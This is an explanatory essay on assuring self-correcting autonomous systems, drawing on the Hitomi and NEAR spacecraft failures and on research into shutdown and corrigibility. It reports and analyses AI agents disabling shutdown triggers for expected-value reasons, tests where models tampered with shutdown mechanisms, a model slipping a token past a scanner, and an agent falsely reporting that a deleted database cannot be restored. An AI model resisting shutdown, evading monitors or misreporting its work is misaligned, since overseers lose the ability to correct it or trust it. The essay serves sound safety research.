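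The guarantee covers the agent's decisions but not their effects. If a sensor falsely reports that a valve is closed, the agent can make a decision that is correct given its beliefs and still cause a leak. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit deliberately, arguing that a proof about the real world would depend on many assumptions buried in a model, where the people relying on the proof might never notice them.

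The method also requires a list of the agent's beliefs and plans that a tool can read. A language model has no such list, so engineers would have to put the model behind a conventional decision-maker and check the decision-maker instead. If the agent adds a plan during its mission, the earlier proof doesn't cover that plan.

### Hitomi's false estimate

Hitomi was an X-ray astronomy satellite that Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched in February 2016 and lost on 26 March. Its software's estimate of its orientation played the same role as a belief, although the software was not a rational agent. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes how that estimate went wrong.

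After the satellite turned toward a new target, its star tracker briefly stopped supplying measurements, leaving the software with a large false correction for the gyroscopes. The software calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating at about 22 degrees an hour. It tried to cancel this movement with the reaction wheels, heavy spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft, and so set the satellite rotating.

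The star tracker soon began to measure Hitomi's true orientation again, but the software rejected its data. Designers had programmed the software to use its own estimate whenever the two differed by more than one degree, because star trackers sometimes give noisy readings. Hitomi also had a separate Sun sensor, but the software did not use it to detect this kind of fault. The sensor was accurate over a narrower range of directions than Hitomi used in normal operation, so using it this way could have triggered needless safe modes and interrupted observations.

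By the last radio contact, the side of the satellite that should have stayed within 30 degrees of the Sun was about 123 degrees away from it. The software never calculated that the angle was dangerous, so even a correct proof that it would respond whenever it calculated a dangerous angle would not have helped.

### Hitomi's untested fallback

The rotation eventually pushed the reaction wheels to their limit, and the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The mode's fixed task was to stop the rotation and find the Sun, but the table specifying which thrusters to fire contained wrong values.

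Controllers had sent up that table on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom that changed its balance. An operator had to copy numbers from one software tool to another and remove the minus signs from some of them. He was doing this for the first time, there was no manual, and he left the signs in.

A simplified example from JAXA shows the effect. The satellite is rotating in one direction, and the software commands a turn in the other direction with a firing time of 100 units.

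| Thruster | Correct table | Wrong table | Wrong table after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The adjustment in the last column was meant to save fuel. The software subtracted the smallest firing time from all four. Because the smallest was −100, this added 100 to each. Thrusters 1 and 3 then fired instead of 2 and 4, which pushed the satellite the wrong way. As it turned faster, the software commanded more braking, which sped up the rotation further until the solar arrays broke off.

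The wrong table is documented, but JAXA received no data from the safe mode itself, so this last part of the account relies on simulations and telescope observations of the debris.

The team had a simulator that could have tested the new table. One operator asked another to run it but did not make clear that the thruster values needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA did not confirm the result before ordering the upload, and no procedure required it to. Prelaunch tests of the control system had found no problems, but the faulty table did not exist then.

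Hitomi's fallback failed even though it had very few cases to check, so limiting what a fallback can do is not enough by itself. Engineers also have to recheck the fallback after each change to the system or its data.

### Safety cases that rely on conventional recovery

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, such as test results or a proof. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates of such arguments for autonomous systems that use machine learning. In one template, guards watch a learned component and start a recovery action when something goes wrong. The possible actions are

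- correcting the vehicle's course
- continuing with less speed or capability
- stopping in a safe state from which the system can resume
- abandoning the task.

In Bloomfield and colleagues' example, conventional software carries out the recovery. They do not develop that part of the argument because engineers already have established methods for verifying such software. This is reasonable for a simple braking routine, but it leaves the hardest part unaddressed if the recovery program is learned or composes its own repairs. Even for conventional software, the argument has to cover the data the program uses and the people who prepare it, as Hitomi illustrates.

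The templates also list reasons to doubt each claim, such as shared failures, oversensitive guards, and a monitor that becomes outdated as the system learns. Engineers can respond with more tests, a simpler design or a narrower claim.

Engineers might be able to make a safety case for self-correction if they claimed only that no repair will cause serious harm, not that repairs will usually work. They would verify a conventional checker that blocks dangerous actions, and a fallback for when the checker blocks everything. The repair program could then be a language model. These safeguards would protect the system, but an unattended mission also needs evidence that the system can finish the mission, which this safety case would not provide.

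### Who verifies the verifier?

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) stresses that an assurance argument is useful only under the conditions it was made for, including its assumptions about the environment and possible faults. A self-correcting system changes some of those conditions when it replaces a controller or reroutes its power, so part of the original evidence no longer applies.

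Leahy and colleagues want such a system to work out how much its changes have weakened the earlier verification. More ambitiously, it could run new simulations and tests and update the evidence itself. But they add, "Verifying the autonomous reverifier then becomes a challenge!" If a second program checks the first, engineers need to verify the second program too, and a third program that checks the second would also need verification.

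Small gaps in testing add up over many changes. If 5% of the system's changes are faulty and its tests miss one faulty change in ten, 0.5% of all changes will be faulty but accepted. Over 100 changes, the system has about a 39% chance of accepting at least one faulty change. The risk is greater if a faulty change can weaken the tests.

Engineers can avoid an endless chain of checkers by using one that the system cannot alter, as they already do in runtime assurance. They verify this checker once, before launch, and it then allows or blocks the system's changes and actions.

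However, a checker that never changes can become wrong, because damage changes the system around it. In the earlier braking example, weaker brakes lengthened the car's stopping distance from 50 m to 90 m. A checker that still uses 50 m will permit actions that lead to a crash. But if the car can change the figure itself, a faulty diagnosis might lower it.

One compromise is to let the system tighten its limits freely but loosen them only after a physical test. A self-driving car could lengthen its stopping distance after one weak braking reading, then shorten it again only after braking well on an empty road. But a few false readings could slow the car for the rest of its journey, and a system that keeps tightening its limits may eventually have no permitted action left.

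### NEAR's unexplained recovery

When people can't fully verify a recovery before or during it, they can still examine it afterwards. NEAR's aborted burn is a good test of how much they can learn, because the spacecraft recovered by itself. Its radio signal disappeared 37 seconds after the burn stopped and did not return for 27 hours. Controllers then found the spacecraft steady and facing the Sun, with a full battery but 29 kg less fuel.

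While the spacecraft was tumbling, its solar panels pointed away from the Sun for long periods. To save power, the fault protection switched off the data recorders, which erased their memory. Hoffman and colleagues had to reconstruct events from partial lists of commands and the highest and lowest values of certain readings, and they took about six weeks to produce a timeline.

The investigators then ran 128 simulations over seven months, mostly on copies of the flight computers with the actual flight software. The simulations matched the first 47 minutes reasonably well. After that, the simulated spacecraft usually recovered quickly. When they made its gyroscopes 7 to 10 times noisier than any measurement supported, it wobbled for hours but didn't settle unless they reduced the noise. The real spacecraft had trouble for more than eight hours, with quiet periods in between, and then settled.

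Better test equipment might have helped. NASA had no spare gyroscope of the same type, and the manufacturer could lend a similar one for only a few days, without a table to spin it on, so the investigators could not find out whether fast rotation made the gyroscopes noisier.

A separate team read the control software but didn't have the resources to review all 80,000 lines completely. It found 17 errors in the code and its data. One of them explained why the first thruster firing to remove rotation began after 37 minutes instead of after the intended 30-minute warm-up. The software had counted a wheel at full speed as stationary and restarted its timer. Some of the other errors could have prolonged the recovery or wasted fuel, but the simulations did not show that they caused the whole event.

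The investigators could not fully explain what had happened to NEAR. Its fault protection had kept the battery from running out, but may also have prolonged the recovery. The spacecraft later orbited the asteroid Eros for a year, as Santo (2002) recounts in *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*. The recovery therefore succeeded, but nobody could say how likely it was to succeed again.

Topcu and colleagues recommend deterministic behaviour, meaning that a system always takes the same action in the same state, because it helps people trace the cause of a failure. But investigators can replay a deterministic program only if they know its starting state, and NEAR's lost recordings contained much of that information.

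### An AI agent's account of its own repair

A language-model agent can write a clear report of its recovery, but the report may be as wrong as any other note it keeps. If the agent deletes a live database and falsely reports that nobody can restore it, a person could still find the backup in minutes. If the agent is unattended, it might overwrite that backup.

Fisher and colleagues note that certification may have to consider why a system acted as well as what it did. A car may exceed the speed limit because its stored limit is wrong or because speeding is the only way to avoid an accident, and engineers would respond differently to each. In the rational agents that Dennis and colleagues study, stored beliefs and goals determine the choice, so a list of them explains it. But a language model's written reasoning is another output of the model, and it may leave out something that influenced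 the choice.

Written reasoning can still help a monitor. The OpenAI model that split up an authentication token, for example, described its workaround in its comments. But the absence of such a comment is only weak evidence that a repair is sound, and it gets weaker if models write down less of their relevant reasoning. Suppose 10% of an agent's repairs are faulty and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor recognises 80% of the faulty repairs from the agent's reasoning, about 2% of the repairs it passes are faulty. That rises to about 7% if it recognises only 30%.

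### Partial remedies and their costs

Limiting the repertoire of actions is the most direct way to reduce the number of cases. With four actions and three steps, there are 64 sequences instead of 100,000. However, the system can then repair fewer faults. If ten actions can fix 90% of faults and the best four can fix 70%, the smaller design leaves three times as many faults unrepaired on a mission where nobody will come to fix them.

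Reversible steps limit the harm of a wrong diagnosis, but engineers need to verify that each step has an undo command that works when the system is damaged. The system must also keep the old software and equipment available, which takes up memory and spare parts. Some resources, such as fuel, can't be restored. When a thruster firing on the NEAR spacecraft exceeded a time limit, the spacecraft switched to a backup computer. After five switches, it stopped enforcing the limit this way to avoid switching forever, and some later firings were very long. A fixed limit on total fuel use would have protected the rest of the mission, but it might have shut off the thrusters before the spacecraft regained control.

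**Protected logs** keep evidence that the recovery cannot erase or rewrite. Recording 1,000 bits per second throughout NEAR's 27 hours of silence would take about 12 megabytes. The storage has to survive a loss of power, and recording uses some of the energy the system needs to keep running. The log should also contain raw sensor readings. If Hitomi had recorded only its calculated orientation, the log would have contained the same error as the calculation. People also have to collect the evidence. Two months after the failed burn, one of NEAR's computers restarted for an unknown reason before controllers had copied its memory, destroying any evidence it held about the earlier failure.

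**An independent check before leaving crisis mode** compares the repair's result with measurements the repair did not use. On Hitomi, a comparison with the Sun sensor could have exposed the false orientation estimate. JAXA suggests that a sensor with a wider view could have triggered a different safe mode, which would have reset the estimate and avoided using the thrusters. But a faulty check can trap a healthy system in crisis mode. If the exit requires three sensors to agree, and each has an independent 5% chance of having failed, the system has about a 14% chance of being unable to leave. Requiring only two to agree reduces this to about 0.7%, but two sensors with the same error could then approve a bad repair.

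A staged return to full operation gives hidden faults time to appear while the system can still go back to its crisis mode. The system might first test its basic controls, then run at low power, then resume the mission. If each stage reveals half of the remaining faulty repairs, three stages reduce a 2% risk of an undetected faulty repair to 0.25%. At one day per stage, a spacecraft with 15 recoveries in ten years would use 45 days for these tests, or about 1.2% of the mission. A three-day delay matters little during a quiet cruise, but a spacecraft can't wait that long during an orbit insertion. Engineers also have to verify the exit test for each stage.

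### Evidence that would justify trust

Designers could first test the checker and fallback by replacing the repair program with one that deliberately proposes the worst actions available. If the system stays safe under every fault the designers can create, its safety depends much less on the quality of the repairs.

The designers would then have to measure how often the real program succeeds. The ten-year mission in the earlier example needed a success rate of about 99.66% per recovery. To show that rate with 95% confidence, the program would have to recover from all of about 880 independent test faults, or from all but one of about 1,400. The tests should include pairs of faults, false sensor readings and faults in the recovery software itself, and the designers should not know the list in advance.

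The testers should compare each diagnosis with the fault they created, because a system that recovers despite a wrong diagnosis does so by luck and may not recover from a different fault. They should also record how much fuel and how many spare parts each recovery used.

After the system changes itself, much of this test evidence is out of date. At ten minutes per simulation, repeating 880 tests would take about six days, which an unattended spacecraft could often spare. But its simulator would have to represent the damage the spacecraft had just suffered. After seven months, NEAR's investigators still could not reproduce what the damaged spacecraft had done, even with working copies of its flight computers.

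## Whether these designs carry over to general AI agents

NEAR's investigators could not reproduce its recovery, but they knew that a recovered spacecraft should be steady, charged and facing the Sun. Nobody has such a short description of a recovered general AI agent, which is meant to take on almost any task a person could. AI researchers disagree about how much of the engineering behind safe modes and fallback controllers can apply to such agents.

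### Achiam and Byrnes on safety engineering

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. He counts himself among the people who fear AI threatens human survival, but calls their wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes such clever people have ever made. In 2022 he urged them to write a specification, which he considered the most important thing the field could do. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of use, how a system should behave and how much error is acceptable.

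Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AGI safety, answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe. He says he is no expert on their methods, but describes them roughly as follows:

- Engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters, and what conditions it will meet.
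- They have a model that predicts the device's performance from the tolerances of its parts, and that allows for parts failing.
- They design tests to produce many measurements, so that any disagreement with the model reveals something they left out.
- They don't rely on the device until it has passed realistic full-scale tests whose measurements also match the model.

Byrnes thinks AGI fails the first requirement. A sensor has to report one quantity at fixed intervals, within known limits on noise and drift. But an AGI that founded and ran a company would be valuable because nobody could say in advance what it should do each day. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written him a specification for a cloud computing business, because that kind of business hadn't been invented yet.

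Byrnes still considers these practices the minimum for any system that must work the first time in a new situation, as Parker's sensor had to in the Sun's corona. The first AGIs able to act freely in the world will also have to work the first time, because there will be no second attempt if they use that freedom to take control. Their specification would presumably describe motives or dispositions instead of actions, and Byrnes says he doesn't know how anyone would write it or test an AGI against it.

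Byrnes argues that designers can't rely only on specifying what the system must not do, such as break the law, because a capable system would find loopholes in any list of literal prohibitions. If the system reliably followed the spirit of its rules, a 300-page list would add nothing to the single rule "Don't do bad things". Nobody can yet guarantee that a system will follow the spirit of either.

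Some readers defend narrower goals in the post's comments. One would start by making a single run of a language model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replies that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Another recommends Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the states that could lead to them, rather than every detail of what the system does.

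Leveson's approach is closest to the design of a crisis mode. A fallback program that closes an agent's connections and saves its work has a short specification, even if the agent has none, so Achiam's advice suits that program well. Byrnes's objection applies to the trigger and the recoverable set. Engineers can calculate the distance a car needs to stop, but they have no comparable model of when an agent running a company can no longer undo what it has started.

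### An agent's reason to avoid its crisis mode

Parker's software doesn't compare the science it would lose in safe mode with the benefit of blocking its light sensors. An agent that pursues a goal can make such a comparison if it knows what triggers its crisis mode and has some way to disable that trigger.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent, an interruption leaves it with 0, and disabling the trigger costs 1. If there is a 20% chance of an interruption, its expected values are

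- 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it leaves the trigger alone
- 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables the trigger.

More generally, if *p* is the chance of an interruption, *V* the value of finishing and *c* the cost of disabling the trigger, the agent gains by disabling it when

*pV* > *c*

With these figures, any chance above 10% is enough. The agent removes the trigger for the same reason it would remove any other obstacle to its task, and it doesn't need a fear of death to do so.

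Designers could add a penalty for tampering, but a fixed penalty won't deter an agent that values finishing its task highly enough. A penalty of 100 would deter this agent but not one that values finishing at 1,000, because avoiding a 20% chance of interruption would be worth 200 to that agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale cannot express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so designers would have to build the crisis mode's precedence into the agent's preferences by ranking the command above every other goal.

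Real agents may not reason this way. In tests, some current models have tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task (*ShutdownMod*, 2026), but Thorstad considers such tests weak evidence about cases where continuing would be catastrophic (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026).

Thorstad also questions the theoretical case. Staying in operation helps with many goals, but an agent may have several, including respect for what people want. Krakovna and Kramar showed that an agent in a new situation is likely to avoid shutdown if it is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. Thorstad replies that modern models carry lessons over to new cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that what most possible goals would favour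 is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

These replies weaken the claim that resistance is likely, but the example shows that little is needed to cause it. A designer who cannot reach the agent after launch still has to plan for resistance.

### Corrigibility and compensation

Soares and colleagues set out the standard account of corrigibility in 2015. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates it as five conditions:

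1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Thorstad's summary of the same paper includes a tendency to repair broken safety measures. This is especially important on a long mission, where the trigger may fail and only the agent can fix it. An agent that tolerated its crisis mode but had no tendency to repair it could let it deteriorate.

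Utility indifference, a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, tries to remove the incentive to disable the trigger by compensating the agent for an interruption. If the agent in the example receives 10 whether it finishes or not, leaving the trigger alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9. If the compensation is 4, leaving the trigger alone is worth 8.8, so the agent disables it. If the compensation is 12, the agent does better by setting off the trigger itself, as long as doing so subtracts less than 1.6 from the 12.

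Any compensation from 5 to 10 works here, but only because disabling the trigger carries a fairly large penalty. If the penalty were 0.1, the compensation would have to be at least 9.5. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes the ideal as a knife edge. He and Soares's group proved that, under conditions that look harmless, agents will rarely be exactly indifferent about when they shut down.

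Even perfect compensation has drawbacks. Thornley points out that Armstrong's agent acts as if it were certain nobody would shut it down, so it has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. It also makes long-term investments that an interruption will probably cut short. For example, an agent that expected to stop tonight might still start a year-long reorganisation of its files.

The agent may also "manage the news" by arranging to shut down after bad news and to resist shutdown after good news. Suppose a mission will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and the compensation equals the average value of missions that run without interruption. If interruptions are random, that average is 5. But if the agent arranges an interruption whenever the mission turns out to be worth 0, every uninterrupted mission is worth 10, so the compensation rises to 10 and the agent's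 expected score doubles without it doing anything useful.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid its crisis mode without working out that the mode is an obstacle. Suppose a monitor stops a warehouse robot each time the robot enters a crowded loading bay, and the robot receives no reward while stopped. The robot may learn to stay away from the bay, or from anywhere the monitor can detect it.

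Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem as safe interruptibility, where the aim is for an agent to learn as if the interruptions had not happened. *The Law of Stop* reports that they showed a learner can come to avoid or seek interruptions, and that designers can make only some learning algorithms safely interruptible.

That suits a person who interrupts a robot for reasons the robot shouldn't try to influence, but it suits an unattended system less well, because the interruptions may carry information the system needs. If a spacecraft's radio overheats whenever it transmits for an hour, and safe mode stops the transmission each time, the software ought to learn to transmit for less time. The designers would have to let it learn from the temperature but not from the override.

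Safe interruptibility also deals with habits that an agent learns from earlier interruptions. But an agent that can plan ahead might foresee the first interruption and disable the trigger before it has ever been interrupted. Nayebi adds that neither safe interruptibility nor utility indifference makes an agent honest or ensures that agents it creates will accept shutdown.

### Deferring to someone who may know better

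Another response gives the agent a reason to keep its off switch. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide whether it may act. The agent is unsure whether its action is good and knows that the person has relevant information.

For example, suppose an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case holds and stops the action if it is bad, waiting for them to decide is worth 7 on average.

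Let *e* be the chance that the person decides wrongly in either case. Waiting is then worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than acting as long as *e* is below about 46%. But if the agent is certain that its action is good, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*) and acting is worth 10, so the agent avoids the off switch if the person makes any mistakes at all. Nayebi reports that giving the person more information, or the agent less, can make the agent less willing to wait, because the decision to wait conveys information.

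Thorstad uses the same idea against Thornley's theorem, which he thinks describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about disasters may want to stop once asked. Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* challenges the off-switch argument, and Thorstad accepts that his own reply depends on the agent caring enough about people's wishes.

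On an unattended mission, a monitor has to take the person's place, and its alarms are often weaker evidence. At the crisis and false-alarm rates described earlier, an alarm has only a 9% chance of being right. Suppose the agent rates the harm of a needless stop and of a missed crisis at 10 each. It should then ignore any alarm that is less than 50% likely to be right. If the designers also rate a needless stop at 10 but a missed crisis at 1,000, because it would harm other people too, they want the agent to stop when the chance of a crisis is as low as about 1%. The agent can therefore understand the alarm correctly and still have a reason to override it.

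Nayebi proposes settling such conflicts by ranking the agent's values. Deferring to a person comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and finally doing the task. Nayebi adds these values together but gives the higher ones enough weight that the task can never outweigh them. The weights can be finite because the task's value has an upper limit. If no task can be worth more than 1,000, for instance, a tampering penalty above 1,000 always outweighs it. Nayebi also proves that small errors in learning these values or in planning cause only a limited chance of failure.

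In this model, a person always replies when the agent waits. If nobody could reply, an agent that ranked deference first would wait for the rest of its mission. Designers could have a program reply instead, but they would need to trust that program's judgment.

### Making the agent neutral about when it stops

Thornley's own proposal limits the agent's preferences. He calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the time until the agent receives a shutdown signal. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

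Combined with some further conditions, POST implies that the agent never gives up anything it values merely to change how likely each trajectory length is. The earlier example illustrates this if the interruption is a permanent shutdown and disabling the trigger reduces its chance to 1% instead of eliminating it.

| | Value if the agent shuts down early | Value if it finishes | Chance of early shutdown | Expected value |
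|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the trigger alone | 0 | 10 | 20% | 8.0 |
| Disable the trigger | −1 | 9 | 1% | 8.9 |

An ordinary agent compares the two options using the last column and disables the trigger. A POST agent compares them separately for each length. It leaves the trigger alone because doing so is better by one point in both cases. This result depends on resistance using up something the agent could have put toward its task, which Thornley expects to be true almost always.

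In *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier version of the proposal, Thornley suggested training agents this way by lowering their reward when they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested such a reward on four language models. On a scale where 1 means choosing each of two lengths half the time, the trained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88. They also completed their tasks almost as well as possible for each length.

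Cullen and colleagues then gave the models written choices in which they could influence when they would shut down, but only by doing worse work. In one, the model could raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 by writing a script to delay shutdown, although its work would be worse whenever shutdown came. Models trained with the new reward made such trades 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained in the ordinary way. In a further test where there was little to gain, the difference was 17 to 27 points.

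The team reran the experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some earlier results. The new figures are encouraging, but they come from fairly small models answering written questions. A lower rate of resistance is also not enough for an agent that may face the choice thousands of times on one mission.

Thornley acknowledges that an agent built to his proposal might block its shutdown button by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it, so he recommends several ways to shut it down. The agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown, but he considers this less likely because the easiest way for it to create an agent is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. POST agents may also manage the news, though he expects this to cause little trouble in practice.

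Recklessness is a more serious problem for an unattended mission. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works, but only 1% if it steals. Working earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3, yet a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent keeps running. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it until it avoids theft, but nobody can do that on an unattended mission.

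The problem is worse if a crisis mode only pauses the agent. If the agent pauses for a day and later shuts down on the same date as it would have anyway, the trajectories with and without the pause have the same length. POST therefore allows the agent to prefer the one without the pause, and to use resources to disable the trigger. Designers could extend POST so that the agent has no preference between trajectories with and without pauses, but then it would have no reason to avoid behaviour that keeps setting off its crisis mode. Designers want the agent to avoid causing emergencies without trying to avoid the alarm, and POST alone does not produce that combination.

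Thorstad argues that the proposal also imposes a "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He describes a game in which an agent collects coins for two steps but can press a button to get three more steps. A fully neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thornley expects real choices to differ from this game, because whatever the agent does, there will nearly always be some chance of each possible length of life. The agent would then choose consistently instead of at random, but it would still ignore how its choice affects how long it lives.

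### Plans that can stop halfway

Even an agent that accepts an interruption may cause harm by stopping. A spacecraft coasts when its software halts, but an agent may have started processes that continue without it. In *Abortable plans*, a 2016 wiki entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink. Pressing the shutdown button stops the AI, but the machines may keep replicating.

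Yudkowsky's answer is for the AI to plan for an abort from the beginning. It would build the machines so that, at any time, one instruction would make them all destroy themselves with very little further action by the AI. The part of the plan that it had already carried out, together with the abort, should have as little effect on the world as possible. If *I*(*k*) is the total effect of carrying out the first *k* steps and then aborting, and *B* is the largest effect that the designers will accept, a plan is abortable when

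*I*(*k*) ≤ *B* for every step *k*

This test resembles the recoverable set because it checks at each point whether a simple response could still make things safe. A fallback program, rather than the agent, should be able to send the abort instruction, since the agent may be what has failed.

The order of the steps can determine whether an agent can safely abort a task partway through. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new system and deletes each original after copying it. If it stops halfway, each system has only 500 of the records. If the agent instead copies everything, checks the copies and only then deletes the originals, it can abort halfway through the copying by deleting the copies. The second plan needs enough storage for both sets.

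Some steps can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the last original copy of a file. An agent can leave these steps until the end of a task and keep them short. If an emergency arises during one, finishing it may do less harm than stopping, as when a spacecraft is firing its engine to enter orbit.

An abort can also partly fail. If one nanomachine in a million failed to carry out the instruction, a thousand out of a billion would survive, and they could replicate. The designers also depend on the agent to predict each plan's effects correctly and to build the abort as described, even though they doubt its motives or competence.

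### Who may end the crisis mode

Once a crisis mode has stopped an agent safely, something has to determine when the agent may resume. If no person can be reached, that could be the agent itself, a timer or a separate checker.

The agent usually has the most information about the fault, but it also has the most to gain from resuming. Suppose resuming is worth 10 if the fault has gone, and designers put the harm of resuming too soon at 990. By the same comparison that sets a trigger's threshold, they want the agent to wait until the chance that the fault remains is below 1%. If the agent counts only its own lost work and puts the harm at 30, it will resume as soon as that chance is below 25%. Even an agent with the right values may estimate the chance wrongly, because the fault may have damaged its judgment. Hitomi's software, for instance, never calculated that the spacecraft's angle to the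 Sun was dangerous.

A fixed timer avoids both problems, provided the agent can't change the clock. Engineers can verify it easily, and it guarantees that a false alarm will not stop the mission forever. It also weakens the agent's reason to disable the trigger. In the earlier example, if the agent expects to resume after a short delay and still achieve 9.5 of its original 10, leaving the trigger alone is worth 9.9, while disabling it is worth 9.

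But a timer can run out while the fault is still there. If 90% of faults clear within a day and the rest never do, a one-day timer restarts a system that is still faulty one time in ten. Designers could double the wait after each failed return, so that five failures in a row would keep the system stopped for 31 days in total. A faulty system would then resume less often, but it could still do serious harm each time it did. Waiting also does nothing to correct a fault in the agent's goals.

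A separate checker that takes its own measurements and doesn't use the agent's model can test the system's condition before releasing it. But it can test only for what its designers have specified. It can confirm that the files are intact and the agent's spending is within its limit, but these tests don't show that the agent's next plan is sound. To test the plan, the designers would need the specification that Byrnes says nobody has.

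Checkers also face a mathematical limit. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate the conditions for corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, the impossible task of predicting whether any given program will eventually stop. But checking is feasible over a fixed number of steps. A checker could approve a day of work at a time, though a plan whose harm appeared only after a week could pass every daily test.

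*The Law of Stop* argues that regulators should rely on permissions and external layers that don't need the agent's cooperation, because nobody can guarantee that a mechanism inside an agent will stop it. For example, a checker could hold the passwords the agent needs for risky actions and release them for a limited time. The agent could still supply a diagnosis and propose a test, but it could not grant itself access. The checker should control access and not just inspect the agent's requests, because an agent can get around inspection, as OpenAI's model did when it slipped a token past a scanner.

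Designers can combine these methods by having a timer set the minimum wait and a checker decide what the agent may do afterwards. They must decide before launch what happens if the checker never approves. If the timer can eventually release the agent anyway, the checker only delays a faulty agent, but if it can't, a broken checker could keep a healthy agent stopped for the rest of its mission. As a compromise, until the checker approves, the agent could resume only work that a simple program can undo.
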